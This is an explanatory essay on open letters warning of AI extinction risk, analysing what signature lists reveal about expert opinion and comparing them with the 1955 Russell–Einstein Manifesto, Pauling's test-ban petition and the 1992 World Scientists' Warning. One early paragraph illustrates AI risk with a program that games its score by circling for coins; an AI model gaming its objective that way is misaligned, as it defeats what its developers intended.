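# Open letters and expert statements on AI extinction risk

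## What a signed statement can show about expert opinion

An open letter, or signed statement, is a public text that people endorse by adding their names. Since 2023, thousands of AI researchers, company heads and public figures have signed statements warning that artificial intelligence could end or endanger humanity. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Later statements called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and in July 2026 employees of AI companies published their own letter. Scientists had earlier signed statements against nuclear weapons in 1955 and about the environment in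 1992.

People cite lists of signatories as evidence of what experts believe and as a reason for legislators to act. How far either use is justified depends on what a signature means and how the signatures were collected.

### Extinction risk and the demand for experts

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. The usual argument for it is that even a system without malice may pursue the goal its engineers gave it in an effective way that nobody wanted. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) illustrates this with a racing game in which a program built to maximise its score may drive in circles collecting coins and never finish the course. The fear is that a far more powerful system could have the same kind of fault, and that its developers would understand its workings too poorly to catch the fault in time. There are no past extinctions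 by AI to count, so any estimate of the risk relies heavily on judgement.

Governments facing a question like this tend to turn to specialists. Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opens a journal issue on expertise and international policy, gave the standard account of how such specialists gain influence. Haas, a political scientist, called them an epistemic community, which he defined as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices they direct at the problem in the belief that human welfare will gain.

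In Haas's account, officials seek advice because they cannot trace how a complex process will unfold, and they often notice how little they understand only after a crisis or shock. Experts can sometimes create that shock themselves with a report that reaches the news and puts pressure on officials. An open letter is an attempt to do this. Haas also described one view in which leaders then defer to whoever can give credible technical advice, and another in which they take only the advice that serves goals they already had. He warned that where the evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions, governments have tended to settle the issue on its political merits.

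That is why campaigners want a consensus signal, meaning evidence that shows outsiders that most experts agree on a question. It is also why their opponents have a motive to publish a counter-letter, a signed text that disputes the first letter or shows that experts disagree.

A list of signatories is not yet an epistemic community in Haas's sense, since people can sign the same sentence while holding different beliefs about causes and remedies. The theory also warrants some caution. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the concept had developed little since 1992 and that most research on it had looked narrowly at groups of scientists in single cases. The AI lists, by contrast, mix academics with executives whose companies build the systems in question.

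### Four things a signature may express

A person may sign a statement because she believes its claim, supports its demands, wants to start a public debate whatever she thinks of the details, or wants to show loyalty to colleagues or an employer. Readers usually assume that everyone on the list believes the claim, but the best available evidence suggests they should be slower to assume this.

Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter, though some did think that slowing down was wise. The software developer James Koppel worried most about existential risk, as signatories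 are usually assumed to. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders held that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alessandro Saffiotti, who works on robotics, hoped to alert the public and politicians. The sample is small, and three quarters of the emails brought no contribution, so these answers can't be read as percentages of all signatories. They do show that experts can sign a letter without believing its stated claim, even when the organisers have approached them personally.

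Loyalty to an employer is harder to detect, because few people will tell an interviewer that they signed to please their boss. It is easier to see in who did not sign. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, avoided criticising any company while he worked for Google and signed the extinction statement after he left. Meyer also noted that nobody from Meta had signed. He suspected that company heads liked the statement because it made their technology sound powerful and left their future options open. This is a guess about their motives, but an executive's signature may serve the firm.

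### Strong texts and vague texts

A letter's wording affects who will sign it. Suppose a letter makes five claims, each accepted by 80% of a field, and that objections to each claim are independent of objections to the others. If researchers sign only when they accept every claim, about 33% (0.8⁵) would sign. If the letter made only one of those claims, 80% would. Real signatories are less strict. Benjamin Rosman, whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, said that you weigh up such a document and sign if it agrees with you on average. Adding claims therefore reduces signatures by less than the calculation implies, but each added claim or demand still gives some people a reason not to sign.

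The organisers of the extinction statement kept it short deliberately. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told *Fortune* that with a longer text "people might object to small details". Columbia Journalism Review also quoted him as saying that a long menu of interventions would have diluted the message. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed, but he signed the one-sentence statement, which asked for no pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had not signed the pause letter, also signed the statement. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the best-known names on the pause letter, did not, so a weaker text does not necessarily keep everyone who accepted a stronger one. The trade-off between strength and numbers applies to a given group of people whom organisers approach in the same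 way, and is a poor guide to raw totals. The pause letter gathered over 50,000 signatures in under two months, many times the few hundred experts whom its organisers had approached in person.

A short statement can attract a broad range of signatories because its ambiguity lets them read it differently. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Hendrycks both signed the 22-word extinction statement. Within days of signing, Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He had read the statement as placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a danger worth serious effort, and he was surprised by headlines that said experts were warning of extinction. Hendrycks, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, urged governments to confront the risk that future AIs could threaten human existence.

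Vague statements may also have less influence on lawmakers. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of protest and the United States Congress, argues that protests with focused messages are more likely to affect policy than unfocused ones. Letters differ from street protests, but the same problem applies, because a legislator who accepts that preventing extinction is a priority still does not know which bill the signatories want.

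### Five hundred names out of ten thousand

If 500 researchers in a hypothetical field of 10,000 signed a letter saying that AI could kill everyone, a newspaper reader could not tell from the list of names what share of the field agreed. The share could be only 5%, if the organisers asked everybody and all 500 researchers who agreed signed. It could also be 50%, if the organisers asked only 1,000 people, chosen at random, and the 500 or so who agreed all signed.

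Bayes' rule states how far the list should move her. In its simplest form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if 50% agree ÷ probability of the evidence if 5% agree)

If the evidence is a count between 450 and 550, it is certain in the 5% world as described. In the 50% world, chance typically moves the total by about 15 names either way, so a count in that range occurs about 99.9% of the time. The fraction in brackets is therefore 0.999, which leaves a reader's odds almost unchanged. A reader who thought the two worlds equally likely still does, and one who began at nine to one against the 50% world stays at nine to one. Five hundred experts may sound like a lot, but the count gives almost no evidence about which of these two worlds is the actual one.

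A signed statement can show the minimum share of experts who agree with it. If 500 signatories make up 5% of a field, and all the signatories believe the claim, then at least 5% of the field believes it. To estimate the actual share, the reader needs to know how many people the organisers asked or allowed to sign. Suppose they asked 1,000 researchers at random and 500 signed. If only 5% of the field agreed, about 50 would have signed, so the reader can be practically sure that the share is closer to 50%. Surveys start with a known number of people asked, which is how Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* could report that 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about their worries.

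That calculation assumes that the people invited were chosen at random. Organisers who know their field will write first to people they expect to agree. If only 5% of the field believes the statement, 1,000 well-aimed invitations could reach all 500 believers. Half of those invited would sign, even though 95% of the field remained unconvinced. Selection refers to the ways in which people who sign differ from those who declined, did not reply or were never invited. Publishing the number of people invited helps only to the extent that they resemble the rest of the field.

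Refusals lower the maximum share of experts who could agree with a statement. If the organisers asked all 10,000 researchers, and 500 signed, 9,000 declined because they disagreed, and 500 never answered, then between 5% and 10% agree. If instead 500 declined and 9,000 never answered, the share could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The reason for a refusal also matters, since a researcher may agree that the danger is real but decline because they oppose the proposed remedy.

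The risk of signing also affects what the number of signatures shows. Suppose that signing puts a researcher's job at risk, and only one in ten of those who agree will sign. If 500 researchers who agree receive the letter, about 50 will sign it. A list of 500 names would therefore suggest that about 5,000 researchers received the letter and agreed with it. Making this estimate requires a rough idea of what share of those who agree stay silent, which outsiders seldom have.

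Each signature is also stronger evidence when signing is risky, because people with weak reasons drop out. Signing is then a costly signal, an act that is more believable because the person risks or gives up something to do it. If signing carries no risk, perhaps 50% of believers sign, along with 10% of non-believers who want to help the debate along or oblige a friend. A signature is then five times as likely from a believer, which raises the probability that the signer is a believer from 50% to 83%. If signing is risky, perhaps 10% of believers and 0.5% of non-believers sign. The list is shorter, but a signature is now twenty times as likely from a believer, and the probability rises to 95%.

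Economists have worked this out for petitions and protests in general. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, modelled them as a way for citizens with scattered information to inform a policy maker, who may use it or ignore it. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, added costs and noise to that model. Their citizens fall into three groups. Some find taking part so cheap or enjoyable that they always do it, and some find it so expensive that they never do. Only those in between act on what they know, so only they convey anything. The gap in expected turnout between a world where the cause is right and one where it is wrong works out as

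(share with supporting evidence if right − share with supporting evidence if wrong) × share of citizens in the middle group

How much the policy maker can learn depends on how large that gap is compared with the noise from activists who turn up whatever the evidence. If 70% of citizens would hold supporting evidence in the first world and 30% in the second, and a fifth of citizens are in the middle group, turnout differs by 8 percentage points. That difference is easy to see when random swings in turnout are about 2 points, but swings of 16 points would hide it.

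Ekmekci and Lauermann find that making it harder to take part can improve communication when the policy maker's leanings are far from the citizens', but that no information gets through if the policy maker would need too much evidence to change course. Informed people then have little reason to take part, which makes turnout even less informative. A letter may therefore convey no information to a legislator who is already firmly against regulating AI, even when its signatories are sincere.

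How many experts agree is a separate question from whether they are right, and their signatures are weaker evidence that they are right if the signatories follow one another. If a second researcher would copy a famous first one whether or not the claim were true, her signature has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and adds no evidence. Barnett argues that when anyone could have predicted that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as the belief of one of them. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that a principle of this kind holds in general and rejects the formal argument for it. It is probably sensible to ask whether the later signatories could have refused and whether they would have been more likely to refuse if the claim were false, both of which are doubtful for a student who signs after her supervisor.

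### Ending a silence

A list of signatures can be poor evidence of how many experts agree and still change how experts behave, because it can create common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. When one student mentions it aloud, the students learn only that the others know it too.

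The same encyclopedia entry uses a picnic to show how this makes people act. Suppose two of the diners have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see the others' faces but not her own, so all of them know that at least one diner is messy. The cook announces this fact anyway, and says he will ring a bell until the messy diners wipe their faces. At the first ring neither moves. Each messy diner then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her face at the first ring. Both therefore realize that they are messy, and they wipe their faces at the second ring.

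A researcher who privately thinks that AI could kill everyone may stay quiet because she supposes her colleagues find the idea absurd, and her silence makes it easier for others who share her worry to suppose the same. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* names this difficulty, along with the aim of creating common knowledge of how many experts and public figures share the concern. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that Hendrycks called the statement a "coming out" and said people wrongly believed that only a handful of experts were worried. For this purpose, 500 names out of 10,000 may be plenty, because the researcher only needs to know that others share her concern and that her colleagues now know it too.

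Publicity seems to affect whether a message changes attitudes. Michael Chwe, who wrote a book on common knowledge, described for the Stanford research centre CASBS an experiment with a radio drama about violence against women. People who heard it alone at home showed no significant change in attitude, but attitudes did change when it played over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. The experiment supports the idea that publicity matters, but it tested a soap opera on villagers, so it doesn't show that any AI letter worked this way.

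A signed statement makes it common knowledge only that certain people signed certain words. Readers may wrongly assume a shared belief, as they did with Schneier, and a prominent enough list can make a minority view look like the view of the field. To judge a particular statement, readers therefore need to know whom the organisers asked, who refused, what the text commits signatories to, what they risked or gave up by signing, and what lawmakers did next that they were not already going to do.

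## The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 and the petition against nuclear tests

In the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of July 1955, eleven people, nearly all scientists, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote it and collected most of the signatures by post. He kept the replies, so historians can read the refusals, which is rarely possible with an open letter. In 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling, one of the eleven, started a much larger petition against nuclear tests. In 1963 the US Senate approved a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test, and historians disagree about how much the scientists' campaigns contributed to its approval.

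### How Russell wrote the text

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Radioactive fallout fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew later died. That April Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had left the American bomb project in 1944, explained the weapon on BBC television. Rotblat (1998), in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*, recalled telling viewers that the hydrogen bomb gave off little more radioactivity than the Hiroshima bomb, as officials claimed. Measurements from the boat then convinced him that radioactivity had increased almost as much as explosive power between the two bombs. He published his findings although the British government tried to stop him, and he kept Russell informed.

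Russell, then 82, described the danger in a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", on 23 December 1954. *Taking a Stand* (Nickerson, 2013), a study based on Russell's letters, puts the audience at about seven million. In January the physicist Max Born wrote to him suggesting a joint statement by Nobel laureates, and named possible signatories. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist, proposed an international conference. Russell preferred a declaration by a few eminent people, including both Communists and anti-Communists, to show that people could agree about the bomb while disagreeing about everything else.

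That aim shaped the wording. Bone (2001), in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement*, traces the text to a corrected typescript of Russell's radio talk, with a handwritten addition that welcomed an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons. Russell disapproved of that policy, and admitted to the geneticist Hermann Muller that he had felt obliged "to conciliate Communist opinion". Muller signed only after Russell let him state a reservation in a footnote. Joliot-Curie obtained two more footnotes and the call for a conference that opens the manifesto. Einstein agreed to sign on 11 April 1955 and died a week later, so Russell could no longer change the substance without losing Einstein's name.

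Russell released the manifesto on 9 July at Caxton Hall in London. He had expected little interest and booked a small room, but ended up in the building's largest hall, which was packed with reporters. Born's name was missing from the manifesto. He had agreed to sign but had also objected to working with well-known Communists, and Russell seems to have taken his letter for a refusal. Russell later apologised and offered a corrected list, which brought the number of names to eleven.

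### What the manifesto claimed and asked for

Russell and Einstein (1955), in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, wrote that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". They feared fallout. A bomb that explodes near the ground or under water throws radioactive particles into the upper air, and these sink slowly and can kill people far from any target. They counted the destruction of London, New York and Moscow among the "minor disasters", because the world might recover from it in a few centuries. Nobody knew how widely the particles would spread. No expert called the worst outcome certain, but the best authorities all said it was possible, and those who knew most were "the most gloomy".

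Those last two claims are about expert opinion, and the manifesto's only evidence for them is its authors' word and the signatures. Unanimous agreement that something is possible is also modest agreement, since an expert who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign beside another who put it at one in two.

The signatories ended with a resolution urging governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle all their disputes peacefully. They argued that banning hydrogen bombs would not be enough, because both sides would start making them again as soon as war broke out. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, write that the signatories also called for an end to nuclear tests, but the manifesto contains no such demand. Anyone who credits it with the later test ban therefore has to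 show that it contributed indirectly.

### The people who refused

Russell sent his draft to Einstein and seventeen others in April 1955, according to Bone, and was still circulating a revised list of proposed signatories in June. Ten people signed besides Russell. The surviving correspondence identifies ten others he approached who did not sign: Niels Bohr, Otto Hahn, Harold Urey, Edgar Adrian, Homi Bhabha, Wolfgang Pauli, Manne Siegbahn, Alexander Haddow, the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltzyn and the Chinese geologist Li Szu-kuang. At most half of those he approached therefore signed. At the launch he said that none of the answers had been unsympathetic, though he also told the press, in *A statement on nuclear weapons*, that some of those he had approached had not yet replied.

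Several of those who refused to sign thought the danger was real but saw no use in saying so. Bohr, the Danish physicist, replied that the perils were already common knowledge and asked what new information a declaration could contain. He also worried that it might interfere with a United Nations conference that summer. Adrian, a British physiologist, wrote that a major war with hydrogen bombs would be enough to send civilisation back to the dark ages, and that this "doesn't need scientists to point out". The manifesto, by contrast, says that the public and many people in authority had not realised what such a war would involve.

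Others declined to sign to protect their standing as neutral experts. Bhabha, an Indian physicist, was collecting data on the effects of hydrogen bombs and thought that signing would prejudice the work, though he was willing to consider a statement once he had finished. Adrian had informal ties to the bodies studying the risks of the tests and wanted to remain an impartial adviser to them. Such men probably had more influence on officials than most signatories did, and they kept that influence partly by declining to sign.

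The other names on the list deterred several more scientists. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 55769* (1996) shows that Russell enclosed a list of suggested signatories with his invitation to Bohr. Urey, an American chemist, told Russell that he disliked some of the people on the list and objected to Communists from democratic countries, but not to those from Communist countries. Siegbahn, a Swedish physicist, thought that the Eastern side had misused peace resolutions as propaganda. Hahn, the German chemist who had helped to discover nuclear fission, gave the number of Communists as his reason. Nickerson quotes his letter as referring to a "very small number" of them, but the German original, which Bone quotes, says "not small".

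A scientist who doesn't sign an open letter may still share its concerns. Hahn did not sign the manifesto, but he and Born were preparing a similar appeal, restricted to scientists with a Western outlook. They issued it from the island of Mainau in Lake Constance on 15 July, six days after Russell's press conference. Eighteen Nobel laureates signed at first, and the number rose to 52 within a year.

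Pauli, the Austrian physicist, came closest to challenging the manifesto's account of expert opinion. He knew that physicists held "very divergent views" on these matters, and he doubted that many scientists would accept such a resolution. He also thought that scientists alone had too little moral weight to persuade governments.

Nickerson sorts the refusals under five reasons, none of which is that a nuclear war would be harmless, so the list of signatories understates how many eminent scientists feared such a war. But the refusers did not necessarily agree with the claim about extinction. Adrian, for example, predicted the collapse of civilisation, which falls far short of extinction. The letters suggest wide agreement that the danger was terrible, but much less agreement on whether it threatened the species or what scientists should do about it.

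They also show how much the choice to sign depended on other people's choices. McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto* notes that Russell approached Einstein because others would sign more readily if Einstein had endorsed it. The signature of someone who signed for that reason adds little evidence beyond Einstein's own. The choice of signatories discouraged Haddow, a British cancer researcher. He was uneasy about signing jointly unless the British names were more representative of British science, and he could not subscribe to every word. After the launch he wrote to congratulate Russell on his courage, and wondered whether he himself had failed in his duty.

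### Governments reply, and scientists meet at Pugwash

Russell sent the manifesto to heads of government, and some of them answered politely. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote on 14 July that "only the abolition of war" could finally remove the perils, according to the Russell Archives. Canada's foreign minister, Lester Pearson, had told his House of Commons on 11 July that nuclear weapons deterred war but also endangered all humanity. The French president's office promised to pass on the details. Siegbahn had predicted something like this in June, when he pointed out that every government already said it wanted peace. Eden could agree with the manifesto without changing British policy, and Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1957.

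The call for a conference had more effect. Within days Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, offered to pay for one at Pugwash, his home village in Nova Scotia. The organisers planned to meet in India instead, but called that off after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and accepted Eaton's offer. They sent 64 invitations. Thirty scientists accepted and 22 came, including seven Americans, three Soviets and one Chinese. Rotblat later said that many of those who declined had earlier engagements, others feared political bias, and only a small minority objected to scientists meddling in such matters.

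The meeting opened in July 1957 in a Masonic lodge that also served as a schoolhouse. Rotblat had thought it more likely than not to break up in disagreement. The Soviet and Western scientists at first seemed to disagree about how dangerous fallout was, but they found they had only approached the question differently, and they agreed on a report. All but two of the 22 participants endorsed the closing public statement. One of the two was the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped write such statements but made a habit of not signing them.

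The participants decided to keep meeting, and in December 1957 the committee in charge had to choose how. Russell wanted large conferences that would address the world, while Szilard wanted small ones that would discuss immediate political problems and address governments. Szilard's side won narrowly in the only vote the committee ever took, so the organisation, which had grown out of a public appeal, chose to do most of its work in private.

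Both blocs tried to use Pugwash. At the first conference, a Soviet interpreter added party propaganda to a speech by the chemist Alexander Topchiev, until a Russian-born American supplied the correct translation. Topchiev later invited Pugwash to join a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat argued against it, and after the committee declined, Topchiev thanked him privately. Topchiev, a Communist Party member, evidently thought a channel the West trusted was more valuable than another endorsement. The American and British governments were suspicious for a few years, then began to see their own uses for the meetings. A Foreign Office official complained in a letter about how hard it was to get Rotblat "to pay any attention to what we think".

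Historians broadly accept that Pugwash worked as a channel. Kraft and Sachse quote one description of it as a "switchboard" that connected people across the blocs, and another of its scientists as "icebreakers". By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference. But Kraft and Sachse warn that much of the early story comes from participants and biographers, and that historians still know only part of how the organisation worked from the inside.

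### Pauling's petition

Opponents of a test ban also gathered scientists' endorsements. In October 1956 Adlai Stevenson was campaigning for the American presidency on a proposal to stop testing hydrogen bombs. The White House gave the Sunday newspapers a memorandum to President Eisenhower from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests. Strauss (1956), in *Memorandum for the President*, reported that a "distinguished and representative group" of American scientists endorsed an attached document on testing. This was in effect a counter-letter organised by a government agency. The list of names could not show that the scientists were representative, though they may well have been distinguished.

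In May 1957, after a speech at Washington University in St Louis, Linus Pauling drafted a short petition with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon. It stated that every nuclear test spread radioactive material over the whole world, damaged people's health and would cause more children to be born with serious defects. It called for an international agreement to stop the tests, and argued that this was feasible while only three countries had the bomb. Colleagues circulated it in universities and laboratories, and more than 2,000 American scientists signed within about two weeks. Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, then sent it abroad. In January 1958 they delivered it to Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, with more than 9,000 signatures. The total eventually reached about 11,000, from 49 countries.

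Pauling told Hammarskjöld he believed the petition represented the feelings of the great majority of the world's scientists. He may have been right, but the signatures could not prove it. The United States alone had well over 100,000 scientists, so the first 2,000 names were at most about 2% of them, and nobody knows how many people saw the appeal and chose not to sign. The manifesto is better documented in this respect, although it has only eleven names. Many of Pauling's signatories also had no special knowledge of radiation. Eisenhower complained that scientists were speaking outside their fields, and said that the campaign looked "almost like an organized affair".

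The petition had one clear advantage over the manifesto because a government could either grant its request or refuse. Eden could agree that war was terrible without committing himself to anything, but agreeing to stop tests would have meant cancelling some.

Three years after the petition began, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated Communist influence, tried to find out who had organised it. It summoned Pauling to a hearing on 21 June 1960, chaired by Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut. The United Nations already had the signatories' names, but Dodd wanted to know who had helped collect the signatures, and told Pauling to return with the relevant letters. Pauling refused to identify his helpers because he believed the subcommittee would use their names to retaliate against them. He risked prison for contempt of Congress. At a second hearing in October he produced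 the signatures but again withheld the collectors' names, and the subcommittee did not pursue a contempt charge.

When a senator asks who carried a petition around a laboratory, the next petition becomes harder to circulate, whatever he does with the answer. A scientist with a government grant or a security clearance had reason to hesitate before helping, and perhaps before signing. The State Department had already refused Pauling a passport in 1952 because of his politics. Because signing was risky in 1950s America, a short list of signatures would have been weak evidence that few scientists agreed.

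### Did the scientists bring about the test ban?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and the US Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

Pugwash has claimed some of the credit for the treaty. Rotblat called it one of Pugwash's first achievements and cited Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British Cabinet who had taken a direct part in the official negotiations. Zuckerman said that pressure from Pugwash "played a real part in pushing us along". His testimony is the most useful because he saw the negotiations from the government's side, but he was speaking nearly thirty years later. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* makes a stronger claim, crediting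 Pugwash with a crucial role. Rotblat himself conceded, when he listed the treaties that Pugwash had worked on, that it is difficult to say how much credit any single group deserves.

Some details of the negotiations support a limited version of the claim. American and Soviet officials had been arguing for years about how to tell an underground test from an earthquake. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, scientists from the two countries proposed sealed automatic stations that would record tremors without foreign inspectors to run them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. The proposal did not produce the treaty, however. The two sides still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left underground tests out.

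The argument that Pauling's petition mattered rests on its effect on public opinion. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), argues that popular protest against the bomb pushed governments towards the test ban, and scientists were among the most prominent protesters. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave Pauling and two protest groups, SANE and Women Strike for Peace, much of the credit for persuading the president, although his own office could have claimed it.

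The timing of the test halts makes the petition's influence hard to establish. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March 1958, two months after the Paulings went to the United Nations, and all three nuclear powers stopped testing that November. By then, however, scientists could also influence Eisenhower through an advisory committee, which told him that a ban could be monitored and would serve American interests. The halt also did not last. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States soon followed, and there were more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year. The petition had the same thousands of signatures in 1962 as in 1958, so they cannot by themselves explain why governments stopped, started and stopped again.

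Fear of fallout is often given as a rival explanation, and it fits the treaty's terms well. The three powers banned the tests that spread radioactive material around the world and kept underground tests, which mostly did not. That exemption would be hard to understand if disarmament had been the main motive. By the early 1960s parents were worrying about strontium-90, a radioactive substance from the tests that gets into milk and then into children's bones. But this explanation competes only partly with the scientists' campaigns, because the public knew about fallout largely from researchers such as Rotblat and Pauling, who sometimes spoke out against their governments' wishes. The *Lucky Dragon* had made headlines before either the manifesto or the petition existed, so the alarm predated both, though the petition helped to keep it going.

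The Cuban missile crisis explains the timing of the 1963 test ban treaty better than anything the scientists did. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, and within ten months they had a treaty after years of failed talks. Kennedy and Khrushchev both came out of the crisis wanting an agreement that would lower the tension. A test ban would not have prevented the crisis, but they chose one because the proposal already existed. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt in 1954, and diplomats and scientists had been working on the details since 1958. Both countries had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests and could keep testing underground, so the ban restricted them less than it would have a few years earlier.

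The campaigns probably helped make a test ban popular and familiar, and the crisis probably made the two leaders willing to sign one. If so, Pauling's petition deserves more credit for the treaty than the manifesto, which never asked for a test ban and contributed mainly by leading to the creation of Pugwash. No one knows how much longer the treaty would have taken without either.

The senators who voted for the treaty had their own reasons. The military chiefs supported it on condition that the country kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests, which reassured senators who feared falling behind. Dodd had already changed his position. In May 1963, less than three years after questioning Pauling about the petition, he joined Hubert Humphrey and more than thirty other senators in proposing a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water. Such a ban needed no inspectors on Soviet soil,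 and the lack of inspectors had been the main objection in the Senate to a wider ban.

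## The World Scientists' Warning to Humanity of 1992 and the Heidelberg Appeal

Russell had collected eleven eminent signatures and Pauling about 11,000, mostly from people unknown to the public. In November 1992 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, published the World Scientists' Warning to Humanity, whose signatories were both numerous and eminent. Some 1,700 senior scientists signed it, including most of the living Nobel laureates in the sciences. Dozens of those laureates also signed the Heidelberg Appeal of the same year, which opponents of environmental regulation later cited against the Warning's cause. An Oregon chemist gathered thousands of signatures against limits on greenhouse gases in 1998, and more than 15,000 scientists signed a second warning in 2017. Politicians on both sides cited these lists in their legislatures.

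### What the Warning claimed and demanded

Henry Kendall, who wrote the Warning, was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He had shared the 1990 Nobel Prize for experiments showing that protons and neutrons contain quarks. He advised the US Department of Defense in the 1960s. *Henry Way Kendall* (Bjorken, Friedman and colleagues, 2009) recounts that by 1969 he had decided he might be more effective "on the outside". He chaired the Union from 1974 and persuaded it to take up climate change in 1989.

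Kendall (1992), in *1992 World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, wrote that people and the natural world were "on a collision course". He covered the ozone layer, fresh water, fisheries, soil, forests and species, often with figures. For example, he wrote that people had degraded 11% of the earth's vegetated land since 1945 and that a third of all living species might be gone by 2100. He thought that no more than "one or a few decades" remained to avert the danger. If people carried on, they might leave the world unable to support life "in the manner that we know", a grave prediction but a vaguer one than human extinction. He was more cautious about global warming, calling the predictions uncertain and saying the effects might be anything from tolerable to very severe, so a scientist who expected mild warming could sign without contradiction.

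Kendall made five demands. People should bring environmentally damaging activities under control, including by moving away from fossil fuels and halting deforestation. They should also use resources more efficiently, stabilise the population, eventually eliminate poverty, and guarantee women equality and control over their reproductive decisions. Kendall said that all five had to be tackled at the same time. No legislature could turn these demands into a bill, and a soil scientist who knew that controlling environmental damage was urgent had no special knowledge of how to eliminate poverty.

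The passages on population have aged worst. Kendall cited a World Bank estimate that the population would not stabilize below 12.4 billion, and a United Nations figure of up to 14 billion. In 2024 the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion. Few of the signatories were demographers, so their signatures added almost no evidence for forecasts that others had made. The Union still keeps the text online, with a note calling parts of it "deeply problematic" because Kendall focused on population and only briefly mentioned the consumption of the rich.

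### How the Union found its signatories

In a paper for the United Nations population conference in Cairo, the Union of Concerned Scientists (1994) said it had approached members of the leading scientific academies on five continents "in an effort to demonstrate consensus" between developed and developing countries. It reported more than 1,600 signatories from 70 countries, 104 of them Nobel laureates. The counts vary with the date. Peace Magazine's *World scientists' warning to humanity* has an early version with 1,575 names and 101 laureates, and the Union later gave the total as "some 1,700".

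The Union told the conference that there should be "no doubt" that a broad consensus was emerging among scientists. It did not report how many academicians it approached, how many refused, or how many signatories worked on the subjects the Warning covered. Academies elect people for distinction in any science, and a particle physicist had written the text. The list of signatories therefore can't show what share of ecologists or climate researchers agreed with the Warning.

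The list is more informative about Nobel laureates, because the number of living laureates is known and most of them signed. The Union had obtained a similarly useful figure in 1990, when over 700 members of the US National Academy of Sciences signed its appeal on global warming. The Academy had fewer than 2,000 members, so at least a third of them signed. Both figures are far better evidence of the group's opinion than any Pauling had for the world's scientists. There is no Nobel Prize for ecology, soil science or demography, however, so the laureates, whose opinion the Warning measured best, were not the scientists who knew most about its subject.

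The Warning had little visible effect on legislators. Governments had already agreed a climate treaty at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, and the US Senate approved it in October, a month before the Warning appeared. Peace Magazine complained that the media had "virtually ignored" the text. In *Climate and nature emergency*, a sympathetic essay on scientists' warnings, Cottey (2022) writes that it was largely forgotten because it was a campaign leaflet and not a journal article. The Union of Concerned Scientists tried again before the Kyoto climate summit with the *World Scientists' Call for Action* (1997), which more than 1,500 scientists signed, including 110 Nobel laureates. But that July the Senate had resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that bound rich countries and exempted poor ones, and the Call did not change the Senate's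 position.

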